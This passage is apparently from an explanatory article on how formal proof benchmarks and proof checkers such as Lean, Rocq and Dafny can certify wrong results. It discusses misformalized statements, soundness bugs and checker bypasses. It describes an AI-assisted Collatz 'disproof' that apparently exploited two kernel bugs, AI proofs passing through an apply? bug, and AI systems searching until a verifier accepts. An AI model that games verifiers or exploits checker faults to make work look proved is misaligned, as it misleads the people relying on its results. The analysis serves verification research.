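Reading every statement by hand doesn't scale, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that look for suspicious patterns. For each subtraction of natural numbers, one checker tries to prove from the hypotheses that the result can't be negative, and warns if it fails. Others search for counterexamples, contradictory hypotheses and declared axioms. The researchers ran the checkers on 13 versions of five benchmarks, 10,318 problems in all. The table gives the main versions. A certified defect has a certificate that a machine can check.

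| Benchmark | Problems | Warnings and defects | Certified defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath (competition and undergraduate) | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet# | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| miniF2F, early Lean 4 version | 488 | 79 | 13 |
| miniF2F, same version after later fixes | 488 | 135 | 6 |
| miniF2F as corrected by Ospanov and colleagues | 488 | 181 | 8 |
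| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

The 13 versions had 4,833 findings in total. Division by a possible zero accounts for 1,518, subtraction that may be cut off at zero for 796, functions such as the square root or logarithm outside their domain for 540, and integer division that rounds for 538. Most of these are only warnings. The researchers checked a sample of 55 warnings from ProverBench and judged 42 to be real problems. The totals also count the same problem several times because many of the versions are copies of one another, so 4,833 out of 10,318 is not an error rate.

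Half of the 398 certified defects are axioms declared in ProverBench's files, which make up 199 of that benchmark's 208 certified defects. A declared axiom is a hazard because a prover may be able to cite it instead of proving anything, but it is not in itself a misformalization. Without the axioms, ProverBench has 9 certified defects in 325 problems, a little under 3%. FormalMath's rate is about 2.5%.

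Those percentages greatly underestimate how many statements are wrong. In ProofNet, the scan certified 5 defects, while *Ground False* found 104 false statements. Even if the two started from somewhat different versions, an automatic search for small counterexamples evidently misses most false theorems about groups and topological spaces. It also can't detect a missing conclusion.

Three of the 8 certified defects in the repaired miniF2F are counterexamples, which conflicts with the report by Ospanov and colleagues that every statement in their set has a Lean proof that compiles. A provable statement has no counterexample unless Lean is unsound. Either the scanned files differ from the proved ones or one of the two checks is mistaken. Until this is resolved, the repaired set may still contain false statements.

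The number of certified defects in miniF2F ranges from 0 to 13 depending on the copy, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that papers often don't specify which copy they used. Two provers with published scores on "miniF2F" may therefore have been tested on different theorems. Errors can also be public long before an audit counts them. On 1 May 2025, in a Zulip Chat Archive thread, Niels Voss refuted a ProverBench theorem about divisibility in one line. The theorem was false because of another undeclared variable.

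Ammanamanchi and colleagues separately classify *evaluation failures*, in which the statement may be fine but the testing software accepts a proof that doesn't demonstrate the skill under test. Their list includes proofs that rely on extra axioms, proofs that hand a calculation to Lean's compiler instead of the kernel, and automation so powerful that it removes the difficulty. It also includes a bug in Lean before version 4.20.0, in which the command `apply?` could leave a hole in a proof and a second error could keep the theorem from reaching the kernel, without an error message. At least three proofs that DeepSeek claimed for its prover were of this kind, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems.

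To test how the defects affect scores, they repaired 20 problems with certified defects by hand. Two small provers had solved none of the original versions, which were unprovable. After the repair, one solved 3 and the other 2, though 20 problems are only enough to illustrate the effect. Corrections can also lower scores. Provers did worse on ProofNet# than on ProofNet because the correction had restored conditions that made the exercises harder. Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu argue in *ProofGate* that reported pass rates on miniF2F and PutnamBench also mix up whether the proof is genuine, whether the statement matches the problem, and whether the problem has any content.

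False statements lower a prover's score and overly weak ones raise it, so the two effects can cancel. Suppose a prover would solve 50 of a benchmark's 100 problems if every statement were right. Ten statements are false, which loses it 5 solutions, and ten others are so weak that it proves all of them instead of half, which adds 5. The score is still 50 although 20 of the statements are wrong, so a plausible score is not evidence that the statements are right.

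Program specifications have the same problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite industrial verification projects in which faulty specifications made up a substantial share of the issues found during proof attempts. These counts leave out most specifications that are too weak, because those don't block a proof.

### Statements written by AI models

People approved the statements in every benchmark above, at least in principle. AI models increasingly write the statements as well, and the error rate then depends on the model.

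The most direct measurement concerns statements that had already been proved, which are the ones that could mislead somebody. *FormalEvolve* (2026) describes a system that searches for different formalizations of the same problem. Its manual audit covered 161 cases, from three methods, in which a model had written the statement and Lean had accepted a proof of it:

| Source of problem | Faithful | Partly faithful | Severely wrong |
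|---|---|---|---|
| ProofNet | 93 | 13 | 26 |
| CombiBench | 18 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 111 | 17 | 33 |

"Severely wrong" means that the statement was vacuous, concerned the wrong object or was otherwise broken. So 31% of the accepted proofs did not solve the problem as posed, and 20% did not address it at all.

Older models were worse at translating problems into formal statements. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* reports manual annotations of 3,752 model translations of ProofNet problems, of which 1,142, or 30%, were equivalent to the original. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* tested statements written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, for contradictory answers and flagged 1.8% of 626 problems, or about 11. Among open-weight translators, whose parameters anyone can download, stronger models produced fewer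 unfaithful statements.

The models have surely improved, but these numbers don't show that the share of wrong statements fell from 70% to 2%. The 1.8% in the last study is a lower bound, because the test flags a statement only if provers manage to prove two different answers to a question that has one. It misses statements that are false for every answer and statements that omit half the problem but still allow only one answer. The problems also came from school competitions, which are easier to formalize than textbook exercises full of definitions.

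Careful formalizers also make mistakes. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, the researchers formalized 50 theorems by hand and reviewed them. Two AI models then searched each file for misformalizations in three rounds and found mistakes in 11 of the 50. The researchers checked the findings, fixed the mistakes before release and have heard of no further errors. By 2 October 2026 one AI prover had proved 40 of the 50 statements, so those 40 are not false, though some may be weaker than the printed theorems.

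### Who decides that a statement is unfaithful

Most of these counts rely on a few experts and a language model. Ospanov and colleagues compared expert and automated judgments directly. With up to 128 attempts per problem, an automated judge approved 97.5% of the translations that a system called Herald produced for the original test problems, while human Lean experts approved 62.7%. For the Kimina autoformalizer, the figures were 98.4% and 90.6%.

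The comparison is uneven because the humans assessed only the first translation that compiled, whereas the automated judge apparently considered all 128. A judge that wrongly approves one bad translation in twenty is almost certain to approve at least one in 128 attempts, so some of the gap comes from the number of attempts. When each system had a single attempt, the automated judge was mostly stricter than the humans. For example, it approved 58.6% of Kimina's translations of those problems, while the humans approved 88.1%. Language models are thus unreliable judges here, but they aren't always too lenient.

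Human annotators also sometimes disagree with one another. For *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, four people with research experience in Lean spent about eight person-months annotating 460 pairs of informal and formal statements. They linked each phrase of the informal text to the corresponding Lean code and marked each link as faithful or not. A second annotator then revised each item and left 81.9% of the links and labels unchanged. Two people starting from scratch would probably agree less, since the second annotator worked from the first one's draft. But two annotators can disagree about where a phrase ends and still agree that the statement is wrong.

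Some disagreements about whether a statement is faithful can't be settled without the surrounding text. For example, what a textbook exercise means by "a vector space V" depends on whether the chapter has fixed the real numbers as scalars. The same researchers prepared 146 items without the surrounding text and found that in 85 of them the statement could be faithful or not, depending on a convention the reader couldn't see. They chose the 146 items for this purpose, so 85 out of 146 is not a general rate. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, recognized only 28.2% of the 85 as impossible to decide and usually chose one interpretation. With the context supplied, its overall verdicts on the full set of 460 were right 93.1% of the time, averaged over faithful and unfaithful items, but it found every defect in only about a third of the defective ones.

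An audit's list of defects is therefore likely to be incomplete, even where its verdict is correct. Some entries are also debatable. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list the linear algebra exercise that lacks its finite-dimensional hypothesis, but the Lean statement is a true theorem that is more general than the original, and readers may disagree about whether that makes it unfaithful. Counts of *false* statements avoid this problem, so they are more reliable when two audits disagree.

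### Open problems

A wrong benchmark statement distorts a score. If the statement is supposed to express an open problem, somebody may announce a solution.

This happened with Erdős 124, where a news outlet reported Aristotle's proof as a claimed solution to a historic puzzle. Ammanamanchi and colleagues blame a previously undetected misformalization, but Erdős himself had left out the hypothesis, so it is fairer to place the error in the source than in the translation. Which of the two was at fault makes no difference to the credit.

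The same paper describes how Boris Alexeev used Aristotle on a larger scale. ChatGPT explained an existing proof and Aristotle turned it into Lean, which produced formal solutions to about ten Erdős problems with little human help. The process also exposed more wrong statements. Problem 56 lacked a hypothesis, and problem 480 had m ≠ 0 where it needed n ≠ 0. The paper doesn't indicate that anyone claimed either one as a solved open problem.

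Errors of this kind are common in collections of open problems. Formal Conjectures, a public repository that states such problems in Lean, held 3,604 statements and had accepted 511 corrections of misformalizations by 2 October 2026, according to *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. If each correction concerned a different statement, about one in seven statements had been wrong. The true share could be lower, because some statements may have needed several corrections, or higher, because nobody knows how many errors remain. An open problem has no known proof to test its statement against, so an error that makes the statement too easy can remain until a prover happens to find it.

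A few bad statements also do more damage here than in a benchmark of exercises. Take 1,000 formal statements, 20 of which are accidentally easy, and a prover that solves half of those 20. That gives 10 accepted proofs of the wrong thing. How much this matters depends on how many of the other 980 the prover can solve (the numbers are invented):

| Solved among the 980 sound statements | Genuine proofs | Share of accepted proofs that prove the wrong thing |
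|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2, as on textbook exercises | 490 | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 98 | 9% |
| 1 in 200, as on very hard open problems | about 5 | about 67% |

The 10 bad proofs barely change the score on the exercises. On very hard problems they make up most of the successes, even though the statements are no more likely to be wrong and the prover is working correctly. That share falls as provers get better at hard problems. Until then, a statement with an accepted proof from a long list of famous conjectures is more likely to be faulty than a typical statement on that list.

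## How a proof checker comes to accept a false theorem

In the benchmark cases, Lean correctly accepted the proofs, but the statements were wrong. A checker can also accept an invalid proof. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a report on a large collaborative project in algebra, distinguishes soundness bugs from proofs of `False` that use contradictory assumptions. A soundness bug makes it possible to prove `False` without any hypotheses. A proof of `False` from the hypotheses of `periodic_word` shows only that no word satisfies them.

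A proof checker can accept a false theorem because its logic is inconsistent, in which case even a flawless kernel would accept the proof. Or the logic may be consistent but the kernel implements it incorrectly, as happened with the Collatz "disproof". Many program verifiers have no kernel, so a mistake in a large solver or translator can directly cause them to report a false result as verified.

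### Inconsistent logics

Letting any property define a set leads to Russell's paradox, in which the set of all sets that do not contain themselves contains itself exactly when it doesn't. The first version of Per Martin-Löf's type theory, from 1971, had a similar problem. It included a type of all types that belonged to itself, and Jean-Yves Girard showed that this made the theory inconsistent. Lean and Rocq avoid the paradox by arranging types in levels called universes, none of which belongs to itself. The natural numbers belong to `Type`, `Type` belongs to `Type 1`, and so on.

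Today's proof assistants are more likely to become unsound through a combination of rules and axioms that look harmless separately. Rocq, called Coq until 2025, has the best public record of such cases. Its developers list critical bugs since version 8.0 in a file named *critical-bugs.md*, which has a section on conflicts with axioms in the libraries. In one case, the axioms of the real-number library were inconsistent with an optional setting that lets definitions in a low universe quantify over all types.

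Another case involved recursion. Rocq's kernel accepts recursive definitions directly, so it has to check that they terminate. The check, called the guard condition, requires each recursive call to be on a smaller argument. Without it, a user could define a function that calls itself forever on the same input and declare that it returns a proof of `False`. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) shows that this takes a single line with the check switched off. The guard condition turned out to be inconsistent with the axiom that Lean calls `propext`, which a Rocq library on sets assumed. Lean can safely have this axiom because its kernel has no guard condition. Instead, Lean's elaborator must rewrite a recursive definition in terms of simpler induction rules that the kernel generates for each type.

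Whether the conflict was a fault in the logic or in the code depends on what Rocq's logic was supposed to be. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021) starts from the question "What calculus is implemented by Coq exactly?" and answers it with a written specification and a type-checker proved correct against it. Without such a specification, the claim that a kernel departs from its logic has no precise meaning. Even with one, someone still has to show that the specified logic is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system as strong as these cannot prove its own consistency. The proofs about Lean's verified checkers are therefore relative to set theory.

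### The Collatz "disproof"

On 25 July 2026 Kumar published a repository containing his AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. It had none of the placeholders that Lean users put in for missing steps, and it could have been right, since nobody knows whether the conjecture is true. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan ruled this out by reducing the disproof to a small proof of `False`, which he reported to Lean's developers. They pushed a fix an hour later, according to the passages of de Moura's post-mortem that Tildes reproduces. Joachim Breitner reviewed the fix and suggested improvements, and the developers released the corrected version, 4.32.2, the same day.

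The fault was in the kernel's treatment of *inductive types*, which are types that a user defines by listing the ways to build their elements. For example:

```
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

A tree is a node with a possibly empty list of smaller trees. The definition is *nested* because `Tree` appears inside `List`, another inductive type. To handle the nesting, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, in effect a copy of `List` that holds only trees.

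Some types have a parameter that none of their contents mention:

```
inductive Tagged (tag : Type) where
  | mk : Nat → Tagged tag
```

`Tagged Bool` and `Tagged Nat` are different types, but an element of either is a natural number with a label. The parameter `tag` is *phantom*. When the kernel generated an auxiliary type from a type with a phantom parameter, it dropped the parameter and the user's argument for it without first checking that argument. A user could therefore supply an expression that breaks the rules of the logic, which was enough to get the kernel to accept a proof of `False`.

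An exploit needs a metaprogram, a Lean program that builds declarations, to get past the front end. The fix makes the kernel check the argument as well.

The repository had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. Nanoda did check the position that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracts one component from a structure, it also names the structure's type, and nanoda did not verify that name. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and its fix came out a week before the report of the Lean bug, so only people with an older copy of nanoda were exposed. The disproof put an expression that old nanoda wrongly accepted in exactly the place that Lean's kernel never looked at. (Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its code for inductive types is a port of Lean's.)

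It is less clear whether the AI model was trying to exploit the bugs. There is no obvious reason for an honest attempt on the Collatz conjecture to bypass the front end, and a single expression is unlikely to fit two unrelated bugs by luck. De Moura also writes that the proof "was built so that" the expression would get past both checkers. This strongly suggests that somebody or something was selecting for proofs that both checkers accept. But a search that kept whatever passed would do that without knowing it was exploiting a fault, so we can't tell from the finished file what the model was trying to do.

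An exploit for a nanoda bug appeared within days of that bug's repair. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner hypothesizes that models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available, so several people found them at around the same time. The other fixes that Lean's developers made that summer fit Breitner's explanation well.

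### Eight soundness fixes in a month

Lean's developers released a fix for another soundness bug three days before Kumar published his repository. By 21 August they had fixed eight soundness issues, which the table lists. They recommend a program called Comparator for checking proofs from people one doesn't trust, and it works from an exported copy of the proof.

| Version | What was wrong | Effect on Comparator or nanoda |
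|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | A definition could contain a variable from outside its scope | Comparator not exposed |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | Unchecked phantom parameters (the Collatz bug) | Comparator exposed, and nanoda only through its own bug |
| 4.33.0, 10 August | A fault in the module system | Comparator not exposed |
| 4.33.0 | The kernel failed to recognize some universe levels that may stand for the universe of propositions | Comparator exposed |
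| 4.33.0 | User-chosen names could clash with the kernel's internal names for nested types | Comparator not exposed |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | Results of equality tests depended on earlier tests | Nanoda rejected the known exploits |
| 4.33.1 | An inconclusive test for propositions counted as a "no" | Nanoda accepted the bogus proof too |
| 4.33.1 | A counter in Lean's runtime could overflow | Nanoda not exposed |

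The notes for Lean version 4.33.0 (Lean, 2026) list twelve kernel-related changes. By the developers' own classification, five are soundness bugs (two of them already fixed in July), one is a "possible soundness issue", and the rest are hardening or changes with no known effect on soundness.

With the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, Patrick Hulin found the bug that prompted version 4.32.1. According to Lean (2026), it could make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, but only if a malicious metaprogram ran in the same process as the kernel. Such a metaprogram already has more direct ways to get bad proofs accepted. The Collatz bug was more serious because it still worked after export to a separate process.

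Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the faults in the last three rows of the table after adversarial testing with the company's internal models. Lean 4.33.1 fixed all three, and the notes for 4.34.0, published three weeks later, describe the same fixes again (Lean, 2026).

The kernel constantly has to check whether two expressions, such as `2 + 2` and `4`, are equal by calculation. Its test never confirms a false equality, but it sometimes misses a true one. For example, it might find that A equals B and that B equals C, but fail to find that A equals C. To save time, the kernel recorded successful tests by putting equal expressions in the same group. After the first two tests, A and C were in one group, so the kernel treated them as equal. If it compared A and C before the other pairs, it did not treat them as equal.

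Every equality inferred from the groups was correct, because if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. But the kernel could give different results for the same pair at different times. A crafted input used this to produce an induction rule that did not match its own computation rule, and the mismatch allowed a proof of `False`. An OpenAI agent wrote two different exploits. The developers replaced the groups with a list of the pairs the kernel had tested.

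**Proofs and data.** Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it has to prevent users from extracting data from a proof. For example, 0 and 1 can each be used to prove that a natural number exists, and if users could extract the number from each proof, 0 would equal 1. The kernel decided whether to apply this protection by testing whether an expression was a proposition. When the test got stuck, the kernel treated the answer as "no" and skipped the protection. Since the fix, the kernel rejects the proof when the test gets stuck. The developers believe that lean4lean never had this bug.

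A memory bug in Lean's runtime could make the kernel accept a false theorem, even though the kernel's logic was not at fault. The runtime counts the references to each object so that it can reuse the object's memory when the count reaches zero. The counter has 32 bits, and on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory an attacker could make it wrap around. Lean could then free an object that the kernel was still using, and the attacker could extend this into a proof of `False`.

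The developers also added checks for faults that nobody had yet found. When a user defines an inductive type, the kernel generates an induction rule for it, and until August it installed that rule without rechecking it. The de Bruijn criterion didn't protect against errors in these rules, because the kernel itself built them. The kernel now checks the rules it generates, to guard against further mistakes in the code that generates them. Broekhoff (2025), in slides on Lean's history, lists "several kernel extensions" among the differences between Lean 4 and its predecessor. One of these extensions is support for nested inductive types, where both the Collatz bug and the name clash arose.

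According to the notes for 4.34.0 (Lean, 2026), Selsam's three faults all need a deliberately constructed input. They matter to somebody who checks proofs from an untrusted source, but not to a team that only checks its own code. For the same reason, eight fixes in a month are not evidence that Lean's earlier theorems are wrong. At least five of the eight came from people working with AI models, so the increase probably happened because people were looking much harder. The number of fixes also doesn't show how many bugs remain.

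In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed Lean marking an absurdly short proof of the theorem as correct. The security company had used GPT-5.6 to find the fault, which was in Lean's handling of text strings, and emphasized that it was not a kernel soundness issue.

### Two decades of bugs in Rocq

Lean's summer would be easier to judge with a long record for comparison, and Rocq's developers have kept one. The copy of their list that accompanies version 8.20 has 49 fixed bugs and 6 open ones, sorted by the part of the system in which they occurred:

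| Where the fault was | Fixed bugs |
|---|---|
| Evaluation, including fast engines for long calculations | 19 |
| Universes | 7 |
| Typing rules, including the guard condition | 6 |
| Conflicts with axioms and definitions in libraries | 6 |
| Modules | 5 |
| Extraction of components from structures | 3 |
| Other | 3 |

The largest group of bugs comes from code meant to make checking faster. Some proofs depend on long calculations, so Rocq has a virtual machine and a native-code compiler that evaluate expressions much faster than the basic method. These have contained ordinary programming errors. One bug confused elements of a type that had more than 256 constructors. Another could translate two different Rocq names into the same name in the programming language OCaml, which made `True` and `False` identical.

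Many of these bugs would be hard to hit by accident. Where the list includes a risk estimate, triggering the bug typically requires a hand-made file, a plugin or an extremely large record. But one bug that Enrico Tassi discovered "could be exploited by mistake", according to the list. Rocq's compiled files left out some of the constraints that keep universes in order, and he found this by running coqchk, Rocq's separate proof checker, on a large mathematical library. Bugs can also last a long time. One error in the guard condition probably dated from version 5.10, before the period that the list covers, and Bruno Barras fixed it only in December 2008.

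How often Rocq has such bugs depends on which bugs are counted. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* reports accepted proofs of `False` at least once a year, and *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* quotes an average of one critical bug a year. The list has 49 fixed bugs over the 20 years from version 8.0 (2004) to version 8.20 (2024), or about two and a half a year. One reason for the higher rate is that the list includes memory corruption, bugs that nobody has turned into a proof of `False`, and errors in how Rocq reports unsafe settings. Both papers also predate some of the entries.

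The guard condition has continued to cause trouble. Among the main changes in version 9.1, Rocq (2025) lists a fix for "incorrect guard checking leading to inconsistencies". In August 2026 several more soundness bugs received CVE numbers, the identifiers that security researchers use for publicly known vulnerabilities:

- OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* (2026) records that, in versions up to 9.2.0, the guard checker did not recheck a type's recursive structure after a certain kind of rewriting.
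- For CVE-2026-72705, another fault in the guard checker, Vasilev (2026) opened a ticket in Red Hat's bug tracker. It closed on 6 October with the arrival of Rocq 9.3.0.
- OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* covers versions up to 9.2.0 and listed no available fix.

VulnCheck's *guard checker accepts non terminating fixpoint via unchecked cross calls* describes another bug, present from Rocq 8.20 until 9.2.0. When several functions called one another, the guard checker could accept a definition that never terminates. Such a definition could be used to construct a number equal to its own successor, and from that a proof of `False`. The proof needed no axioms, plugins or unsafe settings, and `Print Assumptions`, Rocq's equivalent of `#print axioms`, showed nothing unusual. In this respect the bug was worse than most of Lean's, which required a metaprogram or a specially constructed input. A person could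 trigger this one from an ordinary source file, though only with an odd definition.

Rocq's list of soundness bugs is long partly because its developers keep careful records, so it may look bad beside the records of proof assistants that publish less. Commenting on the Collatz case, Machine Logic points out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants too.

### Verifiers with no kernel

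A program verifier such as Dafny depends on other software. The programmer writes the code together with its specification, and Dafny translates both into a simpler language called Boogie. The Boogie tool turns the result into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which searches for values that satisfy a formula. Each formula describes a violation of the specification, so if Z3 reports that no values satisfy any of them, Dafny declares the program correct.

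To check the integer version of `no_overdraft`, a solver would look for a balance and a withdrawal whose difference is negative, and it should find 2 and 3. If it wrongly reported that there were no such values, the verifier would accept a false claim, because there is no kernel to catch the mistake. A bug in either translation could have the same effect by producing the wrong formula. Later proofs could then rely on the false claim, as they can in a proof assistant.

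Researchers look for these bugs mostly by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *Once4All* (2025) used a language model to write generators of test formulas, and the developers of Z3 and another solver, cvc5, confirmed 43 bugs that it found. Of these, 35 were crashes, which don't make a solver accept a false statement, and four were soundness bugs, three in Z3 and one in cvc5. Of all 43 bugs, three in Z3 had gone unnoticed for more than six years.

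A year later, *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026) reported that a tool called Typos had found more bugs in the same two solvers during a six-month campaign. The solvers' developers confirmed 18 new bugs in Z3 and 19 in cvc5. The paper does not suggest that all of these affect correctness, but it describes one that does. Given a formula that mixed whole-number arithmetic with the cosine function, Z3 returned values that did not satisfy it.

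Inside a verifier, however, that error would not produce a false verification. If Z3 wrongly reports a violation, the verifier rejects a program that may be correct. Only the opposite error, in which Z3 reports no violation when there is one, makes the verifier accept a false claim. Solver researchers call both errors "soundness bugs", so counts of solver bugs overstate the danger for verification unless they separate the two.

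Boogie, the layer between Dafny and Z3, has done well in at least one large test. *Model-Based Testing of an Intermediate Verifier Using Executable Operational Semantics* (2025) compared Boogie's verdicts on about a million generated programs with those of a separately written executable model of how Boogie programs behave. Boogie rejected 667,397 of the 667,408 incorrect programs and verified none of the other 11. It also rejected about 20% of the correct programs, because no automatic method can prove every correct program correct and Boogie is designed to err on the side of rejection.

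This is good evidence about the kinds of program that the test generated, because a test of this size would very probably have exposed the problem if Boogie wrongly verified even 5 in a million of them. It is much weaker evidence about Boogie's other features. The paper notes that soundness bugs may be hard to trigger through Boogie without features that interact directly with the solver, such as hints that tell the solver when to use a known fact.

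The available evidence about Dafny itself is less precise. *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods* (2024) describes XDsmith, a tool that generates random Dafny programs whose correct verdict is known in advance, so any other verdict reveals a bug. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), by a researcher who has helped fuzz Dafny's verifier and compiler, covers several similar efforts. Fuzzing led to fifty fixes in Frama-C, a tool that analyses C programs. Another project found several soundness bugs in commercial tools that check whether a hardware design matches its description in C. Chip designers rely on these tools to approve a design for manufacture.

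Even so, this researcher is "not fully sold on the dangers" that bugs in verification tools pose. The doubt is reasonable for a programmer who is honestly trying to write correct code. A solver bug misleads that programmer only if they make a mistake and the resulting formula is one of the few on which the solver's error makes the verifier accept an incorrect program. Fuzzing campaigns measure how many bugs a determined search can find, not how often an ordinary user meets one. An AI system that keeps trying until the verifier accepts its program is more like a fuzzer than an ordinary user.

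## Cases that are neither a wrong statement nor a kernel bug

Trail of Bits published a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that was nonsense, even though its statement was right and Lean's kernel worked as designed. Such cases arise because a kernel establishes only that a low-level statement follows from certain axioms under certain definitions. The reader usually sees just a line of source text with two blue check marks beside it, and can be wrong about the statement, the definitions or the axioms, or about whether the kernel checked the theorem at all.

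### How to believe a machine-checked proof

Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, imagines that somebody hands over some computer files and says that they contain a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. How can the files give anyone a reason to believe the theorem? (The scenario is no longer imaginary. According to Trail of Bits, Anthropic has announced a formalization in 13 million lines of Lean.)

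Pollack asks separately whether the proof is valid and whether it proves the intended statement. Readers who doubt that it is valid can recheck it with a small, simple program after reading the program's code, which is far shorter than the proof. To find out whether the proved formula is Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, they have to read the formal statement, every definition it depends on, and any assumptions the proof leaves unproved. They can skip the lemmas and definitions used only in the proof, because the checker verifies them.

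Pollack also saw a weak point between the two questions. People read text on a screen, while the checker works on an internal tree of symbols. Readers who don't know how the two correspond can't rely on anything the checker reports, however good its kernel is. Pollack thought that discussions of proof assistants with small kernels often overlooked this. Readers must also trust the tool that prints the list of assumptions, because nobody can compile that list by hand from a proof of millions of lines.

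### When the screen shows a different formula

Suppose that a proof assistant leaves out brackets when it prints subtraction. Its kernel correctly proves that 5 − (3 − 1) = 3. The screen shows

5 − 3 − 1 = 3

which is false, because by the usual convention the left side is 1. The kernel has proved nothing false, and the user typed the right statement, yet the system displays a false theorem.

Freek Wiedijk named this kind of fault after Pollack and, in *Pollack-inconsistency* (2012), examined several proof assistants for it, including HOL Light and Isabelle. In Kubota's summary, a system is Pollack-consistent if it can correctly parse the formulas it prints. A program can test this by printing a formula, reading the text back and comparing the result with the original. The imaginary system fails because it reads its own output as (5 − 3) − 1 = 3. The developers of the proof system R0 apply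 the test to whole proofs. R0 prints them, reads them back and prints them again, and stops if the two outputs differ.

Mark Adams, who wrote the proof checker HOL Zero, pointed out in reply to Kubota that passing this test is not enough. A system could print "true" as "false" and read "false" as "true". Every formula would come through the round trip unchanged, but anyone reading the screen would be misled. Adams calls the missing property *faithfulness*. A program can run the round trip automatically, but testing faithfulness requires someone who knows what the symbols are supposed to mean.

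Closing this gap conflicts with mathematicians' wish to add their own notation, because any mechanism that allows this can also produce misleading text. In a discussion that Schmalz started on the Isabelle mailing list, Lars Noschinski says that HOL Zero is designed to prevent users from reconfiguring the parser and printer in a way that confuses people. Kubota suspects that full protection against a malicious user is possible only in less interactive systems, such as HOL Zero and R0. Pollack's compromise is to allow any notation during everyday work, as long as the system also has a simple official syntax that it can both print and read.

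A printing fault is separate from both main failures. The statement S means P and follows from the axioms, but the text on the screen is not S.

A *redefinition*, by contrast, is a wrong statement, like the Olympiad problem with too many red points. Suppose that a file defines its own `Prime`, which holds for every odd number, and then proves a theorem about `Prime`. The text accurately represents what the kernel checked, but S doesn't mean what the reader thinks. Pollack's rule about reading every definition would expose the problem. Redefined notation is harder to find, because the change may be in an imported file. According to Lean's reference manual, the blue check marks mean that Lean has interpreted the statement using the syntax defined in the current file and its imports, so the same line of text can be a different proposition in another file.

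### Unfinished proofs and extra axioms

Lean users write `sorry` where a proof is missing, so that they can work on other parts of a project first. This file states Goldbach's conjecture, skips the proof and then uses the conjecture:

```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h₁ : Even n) (h₂ : 2 < n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n := by
  sorry

theorem goldbach_double (n : ℕ) (h : 1 < n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = 2 * n :=
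  goldbach (2 * n) (even_two_mul n) (by omega)
```

Lean warns about the first theorem. The second has no gap in its own proof, so it gets the blue check marks, although it only restates Goldbach's conjecture. In a real project, the two theorems might be in different files, thousands of lines apart.

Lean does keep track of the gap. The elaborator turns every `sorry` into a use of an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can stand in for a proof of anything. The command `#print axioms goldbach_double` lists every axiom the proof depends on, directly or indirectly, including `sorryAx` and any axioms declared by a user. If the list is accurate and contains only the three standard axioms, the proof has no unfinished parts.

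The kernel makes no mistake in these cases. If a proof of S uses an extra axiom A, the kernel has in effect established "if A, then S". That is weaker than S, and if A is false it is vacuous. Logically, then, a hidden axiom has the same effect as an unwanted hypothesis, and it belongs with wrong statements. It is much easier to find, though. Detecting it takes one command, and a person is needed only to decide whether the extra axiom is acceptable. (It can be, for example when a researcher openly assumes an unproved conjecture.)

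People who collect proofs from AI models often look for such gaps in the model's text. In *MathlibLemma*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a library of 1,506 proofs of small facts missing from Mathlib. Besides requiring that Lean accept each proof, they applied a "proof-bypass screen", which removes comments from the generated code and rejects anything that contains `sorry` or its equivalents, or that declares a new axiom or an opaque object. This catches the obvious cases, but their list of terms omits native evaluation, described below, which can add an axiom without the word `axiom` appearing in the model's text. The axiom listing is the better test because it examines the finished proof.

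### Code that runs during compilation

The proof commands in a Lean file are programs that Lean runs when it compiles the file, and users can write new ones. The reference manual warns that they can perform arbitrary actions, so a hostile library can compromise the computer and make any later check on it unreliable.

Less drastic interference is also possible. Rute (2025), in *FRO's new verifier*, a forum thread about a new tool from the organization that develops Lean, lists the exploits he knew of. A file could change the behavior of Lean's keywords, turn off the kernel check, or add a theorem to Lean's records without the kernel's approval. It could also make Lean crash in a way that kept the theorem out of the records. A program that rechecks all recorded theorems would then find nothing wrong, because the bad one isn't there. Rute also lists a bug in the axiom listing, which could report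 no axioms for a proof that used some. Pollack had foreseen this problem with tools that print assumptions.

Like a soundness bug, these failures can make any statement look proved, and an independent check of the finished proof exposes most of them. But even a flawless kernel would not prevent them, because either the kernel never checked the proof or something else changed the report of its result.

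How much a user should worry depends on where the proof comes from. The manual distinguishes *honest* proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from *malicious* ones, which are meant to mislead. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category, which is a sensible precaution even if the model doesn't intend to mislead. An honest author is very unlikely to add a theorem to Lean's records by accident, but some failures of this type can happen without intent, such as the `apply?` bug behind some of DeepSeek's claimed proofs.

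### The Fermat proof that fits in the margin
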